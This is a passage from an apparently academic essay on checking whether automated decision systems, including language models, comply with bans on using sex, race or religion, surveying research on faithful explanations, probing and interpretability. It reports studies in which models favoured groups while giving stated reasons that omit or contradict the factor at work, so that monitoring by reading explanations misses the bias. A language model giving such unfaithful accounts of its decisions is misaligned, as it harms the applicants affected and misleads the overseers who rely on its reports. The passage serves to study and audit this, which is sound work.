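Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more optimistic about one kind of complaint. They think Kenji can demand a review if he would have got a job had he been white. The two papers are mostly about different norms. Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether the prediction was right, but even a correct prediction can violate a ban on counting ethnicity, and a single pair of cases can prove the violation.

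Kenji may have difficulty getting that counterfactual. The closest change that would have got him the job might be one more year of experience, and a program that returns only the closest change would not mention ethnicity. The decision may also depend on a combination of attributes. A black woman who was rejected might also have been rejected as a white woman or as a black man, but accepted as a white man. Huang and Grote warn that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of forbidden features. This seems manageable for the few attributes that discrimination law usually protects. Six yes-or-no attributes give 63 combinations, which a program can test quickly, though applicants would not want to read all the results. Huang and Grote suggest letting people submit a limited number of altered files themselves.

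### Credit refusal notices

Many people receive a much shorter explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who hears only that she has an "insufficient credit history". She can't verify the assessment or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send a notice giving the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or to use any particular method of choosing the reasons. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The method takes the difference between the applicant's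 score and that of an approved reference applicant, divides it among the factors much as SHAP does, and lists the factors with the largest shares.

In the example, an applicant's risk score depends on four factors. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share of the difference | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
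|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose score is more than 6 above the reference applicant's, and this applicant's score is 9.5 above. Correcting either listed factor leaves her at 6.5 or 7, so the bank still refuses her. Correcting her use of credit brings her down to 5.5, and she gets the loan. If the bank's figure for her use of credit was a mistake, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

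Whether this notice is faithful depends on how we measure faithfulness. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports the factors that produced the decision. One common criterion, sufficiency, measures how much of the score remains when only the listed factors are kept. By this criterion, the most faithful list is missed payments and inquiries, which keep 5.5 of the 9.5 points. Another, comprehensiveness, measures how far the score falls when the listed factors are removed. By this criterion, the most faithful list is missed payments and either of the two factors that interact, because removing them lowers the score by 7.

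Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring explanations to be faithful doesn't determine which criterion is right, so the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose. American notices are supposed to help applicants improve their applications and correct errors, which favours listing the factors whose correction would help most. But this rule can also fail when a penalty applies if at least one of two problems is present. Correcting either problem alone changes nothing, so neither would be listed. They find the choice of reference applicant clearer. This applicant should be close to the standard for approval, because the notice is meant to show where the application fell short of that standard.

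Congress also wanted the notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions. A list of the largest contributions can fail to do this even when every entry is true. When Nadia's bank used a points formula, the points for being a woman took her over the limit, but she got more points for each of two other factors, her debts and her short credit history, so a notice with two reasons would have listed only those. An auditor who reran her file with only the entry for sex changed would have found the violation with one query.

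## Stated reasons and internal workings as evidence of how a decision was reached

The auditor caught the bank by rerunning Nadia's file with only the entry for sex changed and getting a different decision. The same query cannot expose system B, which allows women an extra 50 pence of capital but still decides every whole-pound claim correctly. If a norm forbids any use of sex in a decision, a checker needs evidence about how the system reaches its decisions. When the system is a language model, she can ask it for its reasons. With white-box access, she can also examine the calculation.

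### Plausible and faithful reasons

Suppose Nadia's bank replaces its network with a language model, which reads her file, refuses the loan and writes that her payments are too high for her income. It may write this reason before the decision, in a step-by-step "chain of thought", or afterwards, when someone asks. Either way, it generates the reason as it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reason describes what produced the refusal.

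Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) and its utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals). Nadia may find the model's explanation plausible, and it may even be useful if it leads her to pay off a debt, but it can still be false about how the decision was reached.

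*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It is incomplete if it omits a fact that influenced the decision, and unsound if it cites a fact that had no influence. The paper's example of an incomplete explanation comes from earlier research in which GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. In 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations gave gender as a reason. One cited the younger woman's problem-solving skills, and another cited the older woman's life experience.

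The loan officer's letter to Nadia omitted a factor that affected the decision and cited one that did not. Which fault matters more depends on the norm. If the norm forbids counting sex, omitting it from the stated reasons can hide a violation. If the norm requires the bank to apply its 35% limit, citing the limit can make it look as if the bank applied it when it did not.

### Changing one fact and reading the reasons

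In most tests of stated reasons, the checker runs the model on a case and on a copy that differs in one fact, then notes whether the decision changes and whether the model gives that fact as a reason.

| | The model cites the fact | The model does not cite the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The decision changes | Faithful about this fact | Omission |
| The decision stays the same | Possibly an idle citation | No sign of a fault |

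The lower left entry is "possibly" because a fact can contribute to a decision without being decisive, for example when Nadia's debts and her short credit history are each enough for a refusal.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the test for hiring, loans and university admissions in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). One language model read 30 files for each task and proposed facts that might affect the decision, and the software then produced versions of each file with and without these facts. Seven models decided up to 2,500 cases per fact. The researchers reported an unstated influence if a fact shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

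In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without disclosing this in their stated reasons, and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly by three to five percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. In one pair of applications that differed only in religion, its stated reasons described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. It cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where changing the religion changed the decision.

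That last figure is hard to interpret because chance could explain most of the flips. An effect of 3.7 points over 2,500 applications is about 93 extra approvals, and the reported significance level implies roughly 350 flips in total, perhaps 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. Language models often answer the same file differently on different runs, and the model would be right not to mention religion when explaining a flip caused by chance. But even if all of its 43 or so mentions of religion fell on the 93 cases that religion probably decided, the model left religion out of its explanations for more than half of those cases.

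One race-related fact appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's, and Grok's admissions answers included the argument that an applicant's background "adds diversity value". A model that discloses its use of race can still violate a ban on counting race, but its explanations make the violation easier to find.

The test covers only the facts that somebody thinks to vary. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, their software caught 85% of the planted biases. If a norm forbids counting religion, the shift in decisions is enough to prove a violation. Judging by the model's stated reasons, a bank that monitored it by reading its explanations would probably have missed the problem.

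### Supplying the fact that was missing

A checker can also choose an intervention based on the model's stated reason. If a model says that it rejected an option because some fact was missing, the checker can supply the fact and ask again. Rastogi (2026) did this with small open models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, where the candidates are answer options in a quiz, not job applicants.

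For one question, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify which of two films had the director who died later. It chose one of six films, and its stated reason for ruling out another was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death to that profile, and the model switched to that film. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, the model kept its first choice.

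The table counts the items where only one of the two sentences moved the choice to the rejected option. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the content had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Models and options | Only the missing fact moved the choice | Only the irrelevant sentence did | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | 25 | 7 | 0.021 |
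| Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 | 1.0 |
| The first three models, six options | 32 | 15 | 0.149 |

The first row is evidence that the stated reasons had a small effect on the choices. The net difference is 18 items out of about 380, or 5%, and the other rows do not clearly show the same effect. An unchanged choice doesn't prove that the stated reason had no effect, because the option may have had other defects.

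The strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence. With six options, adding it to the rejected option moved the choice there in 36 cases where adding it to an option the model had never mentioned had no such effect. The reverse happened in only nine cases. Perhaps any disturbance is enough to move a model towards its second choice. A checker who edits a file and sees the decision change therefore needs to try a neutral edit in the same place before attributing the change to the edit's content.

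About 32% of the model's specific complaints could be shown to be false without any intervention, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. An early version of Rastogi's software recorded the rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses he could check, and would have produced six significant results instead of four. He concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons caused the original choices.

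### Reasons that help to predict decisions

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their observers were five other language models. Each saw a case and the decision on it, and predicted the decision on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. If *a* is the observers' accuracy without explanations and *b* their accuracy with them, the score is

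(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

An improvement from 70% to 80% closes 10 of the 30 missing points and scores one third.

They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as heart disease, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair differed in at most two facts, and most came from real data. Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which gives scores between 11% and 37%.

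Some explanations failed badly, which the averages don't show. For the ten models with published figures, all five observers predicted wrongly in 6% to 15% of cases after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where a checker of moral norms would most need them. The average score there was only 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

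Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, a small but statistically clear difference, from which they infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The other model's explanation still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit of the original model's own, which suggests that most of the benefit came from spelling out a sensible rationale for the answer.

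The measure has a more basic limit when used to check process compliance. Suppose system B came with an explanation that correctly described system A. Readers could use it to predict every decision B makes on whole-pound claims, so the explanation would get a perfect score even though it left out B's term for sex. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) traces a similar weakness in faithfulness tests to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. It objects to this assumption because a language model's answers can vary from run to run. The assumption can fail even without such variation, as it does for A and B.

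Other tests give mixed evidence on whether self-explanations improve as models grow. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models were asked to edit a case so that their own decision would change, and the edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend among the Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among commercial models. Models' descriptions of their own states, such as "I'm uncertain", seem less reliable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that these descriptions change with the framing even when the functional state they are supposed to describe stays the same.

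### Training for faithfulness, and removing what goes unmentioned

A developer could try to train models to report what influenced their answers. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and rewarded a model for mentioning those words if they had changed its answer and omitting them if they had not. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" before "stays late" changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take the credit, the model's explanation should mention that word.

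The paper reports the correlation between whether inserted words changed a model's answer and whether the model mentioned them, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Training on randomly inserted words raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. The words changed the answer in half of the test cases. If a model also mentions them half the time, a correlation of 0.54 means that influence and mention agree in 77% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The paper reports higher correlations for hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", but the same two figures also appear for a different training method and task, so one pair may be a mistake.

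The skill transferred poorly. Llama trained on random words scored 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed no such transfer. A bank could not assume that a model trained to report the influence of random adverbs would also report the influence of religion. Before training began, the researchers recorded which words changed the answers, and they did not update the record as the model changed. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model's decisions coming to match the old record more closely.

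Luo and colleagues change the decision to fit the explanation. A second language model lists the facts in the case and deletes those that the explanation does not cite. The first model then decides the case again using only the remaining facts. In the nurse example, the explanation does not cite gender, so the model bases its final decision on a description that omits it.

They tried this on quiz questions with a hint about the answer, and used several measures of faithfulness. One was the correlation between each fact's effect on the answer and how often the model cited that fact. For Qwen3.5 9B, this correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87. Simply telling the model to ignore hints raised it to 0.48. Another measure was how often the model admitted to a hint that had changed its answer, and the instruction lowered this from 0.23 to 0.02. A developer could therefore report that the instruction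 made the model more or less faithful, depending on the measure.

Deleting the entry for sex prevents the model from using it in the final decision. But sex may still influence which facts the first explanation cites, and therefore which facts remain in the shortened case. If the model cites experience when the woman has more of it and problem-solving skills when she has those, the shortened case already favours her. An agency that knows which facts its norms forbid would do better to delete them before the first query.

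### Finding a fact inside the model

Probing tests whether someone can read a particular fact from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before reaching a decision. The checker collects activations for many files, trains a simple classifier to predict the claimant's sex from them, and tests the classifier on new files. If it predicts well, the activations carry information about sex.

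They may carry it without affecting anything. Imagine a network that copies the claimant's sex into an internal unit *h*, which is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and then tests capital *c* with

score = 3000 − *c* + *v*·*h*.

It passes anyone with a score of at least 0. It is system A with a useless extra unit when *v* = 0, and system B when *v* = 0.5. A probe predicts sex perfectly from *h* in both cases, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show which network complies.

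A causal intervention can show whether the network uses *h*. The checker runs the network on a man's file, sets *h* to 1 without directly changing anything else, and lets the calculation continue. The score stays the same in A and rises by 0.5 in B. She has to look at the score because the decision never changes on whole-pound claims. The probe's finding might be relevant to a norm that forbids an agency to hold data about sex, but checking a norm about the use of that data requires the intervention.

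In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied how three small open models represent expertise. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for beginners' sentences, and took the result as the direction that represents expertise. Then they gave the models 111 CVs for an IT job, with names that suggested different sexes and races, and pushed the activations along this direction or against it. The table shows the percentage of applicants each model would hire.

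| Model | Pushed towards "novice" | Unchanged | Pushed towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

The direction clearly can affect hiring. The internal signals also differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate bias. This follows from their definition of bias, since they count a difference in the internal representation as bias in itself.

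A checker enforcing a ban on using race must also show that the natural differences between groups are large enough to move a score, since the researchers' intervention may have been much stronger than those differences. But the equal hiring rates don't show that the models comply either, because a gap of three or four points could easily go unnoticed with only 111 CVs.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, provide more direct evidence that models use race and gender in hiring decisions. They edited the internal directions for race and gender in four open models and repeated the decisions. Instructions not to discriminate had left gaps of up to 7.6%, and the edit typically reduced them to below 2.5%. The edit worked even when a CV revealed race only through the applicant's college. If neutralising a piece of information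 shrinks the gap, the model was probably using it. A failed edit would be weaker evidence that the model wasn't using the information, because the network may also encode it elsewhere.

### More than one account can fit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. They often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour when they hold the rest at constant values. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit can have several interpretations.

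This matters for a ban on using sex, as a toy example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes clear. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each be 0 or 1, and let *p* ⊕ *q* be 1 when exactly one of *p* and *q* is 1. Their network combines six parts:

*x*₂ ⊕ *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₁ ⊕ (*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) ⊕ (*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) ⊕ (*x*₂ ⊕ *x*₂).

Equal terms cancel, so the output is always *x*₂. Suppose *x*₁ is a claimant's sex and *x*₂ is whether the claimant meets the capital limit. The first part alone is a circuit that gives the right output without using sex. The second and fourth parts together also form such a circuit, since *x*₁ ⊕ (*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) = *x*₂, but both parts use sex. A developer could truthfully present the first circuit as an account that matches the network on every input, although four of the network's six parts use sex.

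Another weakness is that researchers usually compare a circuit with its network only on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to prove that the outputs of the two stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a region. On standard image-recognition networks, tiny changes to the input made circuits that had passed the usual comparison stop matching the network. The proof shows only that a circuit matches the network's outputs, so it does not rule out a rival circuit that also matches them.

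### How understanding can shorten a proof

Understanding a network can also help prove something about its outputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

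The researchers then worked out that each model gives every number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, and copies the heavily weighted numbers to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore concentrate on simple inputs that contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). If the model gets all the simple inputs related to a given input right, even in the worst order, it also gets that input right. The proof has to consider at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of three numbers.

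| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Up to three different numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof that uses more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It guarantees less because the researchers' explanation is incomplete, and they have to assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. For the same reason, a mistaken explanation only weakens the guarantee and cannot produce a false proof, so the strength of the guarantee is a good test of the explanation.

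The method can prove any property of outputs that someone can specify, so a checker could in principle replace accuracy with the share of applicants a model treats the same regardless of sex. The explanation would reduce the work of proving this, but it would not be part of what the checker proves. The method is hard to apply to large models because small unexplained terms add up from one component to the next. If a proof assumes that these terms always combine in the worst way, its guarantee soon becomes worthless.

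Later work has done more to reduce the human effort than to overcome this obstacle. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and others showed in 2025 that a more detailed explanation gives a stronger guarantee for a proof of the same length, at least in networks trained to compute the operations of mathematical groups. People previously had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. The 2026 paper outlines how to build one from a crosscoder, a tool that automatically breaks down the activations of many layers into a common set of features. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single layer but not for the whole model.

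The Alignment Research Center aims for good estimates instead of proof. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input, by tracking the approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation of sampling for the same accuracy. Its advantage grew for rarer events, which are the hardest to rule out by random testing. But these networks had random weights and random inputs, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on a trained model that decides benefit claims.

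### Whether people meet the same standard

An obvious objection to asking a language model for faithful reasons is that people often cannot give them either.

1. People often don't know what produced their decisions, and sincerely make up reasons afterwards.
2. Institutions nevertheless let officials decide and accept the reasons they give.
3. It is arbitrary to demand more of a machine than of the official it replaces.
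4. A plausible reason from a language model should therefore be enough.

There is good evidence for the first step. Rastogi cites an experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and then received the one they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed, and the others explained a choice they had not made. Choosing a face is very different from deciding a benefit claim with the file at hand, but Kant had already doubted that people can be sure of their own motives.

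The second step is much weaker. When it matters why a decision was made, institutions don't rely only on the reasons officials give. Judges step aside from cases in which they have a stake, and examiners mark papers without seeing the names. Researchers have tested employers by sending them matching CVs with different names, and Fuentes and Mueller adapted their hiring task from an experiment of this kind. Treating machines and people alike would therefore mean testing machines too.

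It can also be fair to demand more of the machine, because checkers can get better evidence about it. An official who has just refused Nadia cannot decide her case again from scratch as if she were a man, since he remembers it. A bank can give a language model the same file a thousand times, with or without the entry for sex, and the model need not remember any earlier run. A checker with access to the model's parameters can also change a single internal quantity, which nobody can do to an official.

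The number of decisions matters as well. If an agency used one model for 200,000 claims a year, a bias of 3.7 percentage points would affect about 7,400 of them, all in the same direction. A thousand caseworkers may each be more biased than that, but their biases will partly cancel out unless they share them. (The comparison doesn't always favour people, because a developer who finds the model's bias may be able to correct it for everyone at once.)

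The objection succeeds against anyone who would reject a language model merely because its explanations are sometimes unfaithful, when the alternative is an official whose explanations nobody has tested. But it doesn't show that a plausible reason is evidence of process compliance, whether the reason comes from a model or an official.

An official's stated reason can also commit her to a rule, as well as report a cause. If she tells Nadia that the bank does not lend above 35%, colleagues can hold her to that in the next case, and a court can question her about it under oath. GPT-5.2 stated a principle about not taking active measures but dropped it when the men and women swapped places, and nobody could hold the model to account. The bank can make up for this by adopting the model's stated reason as its own rule and using a monitor to enforce it on later applicants.
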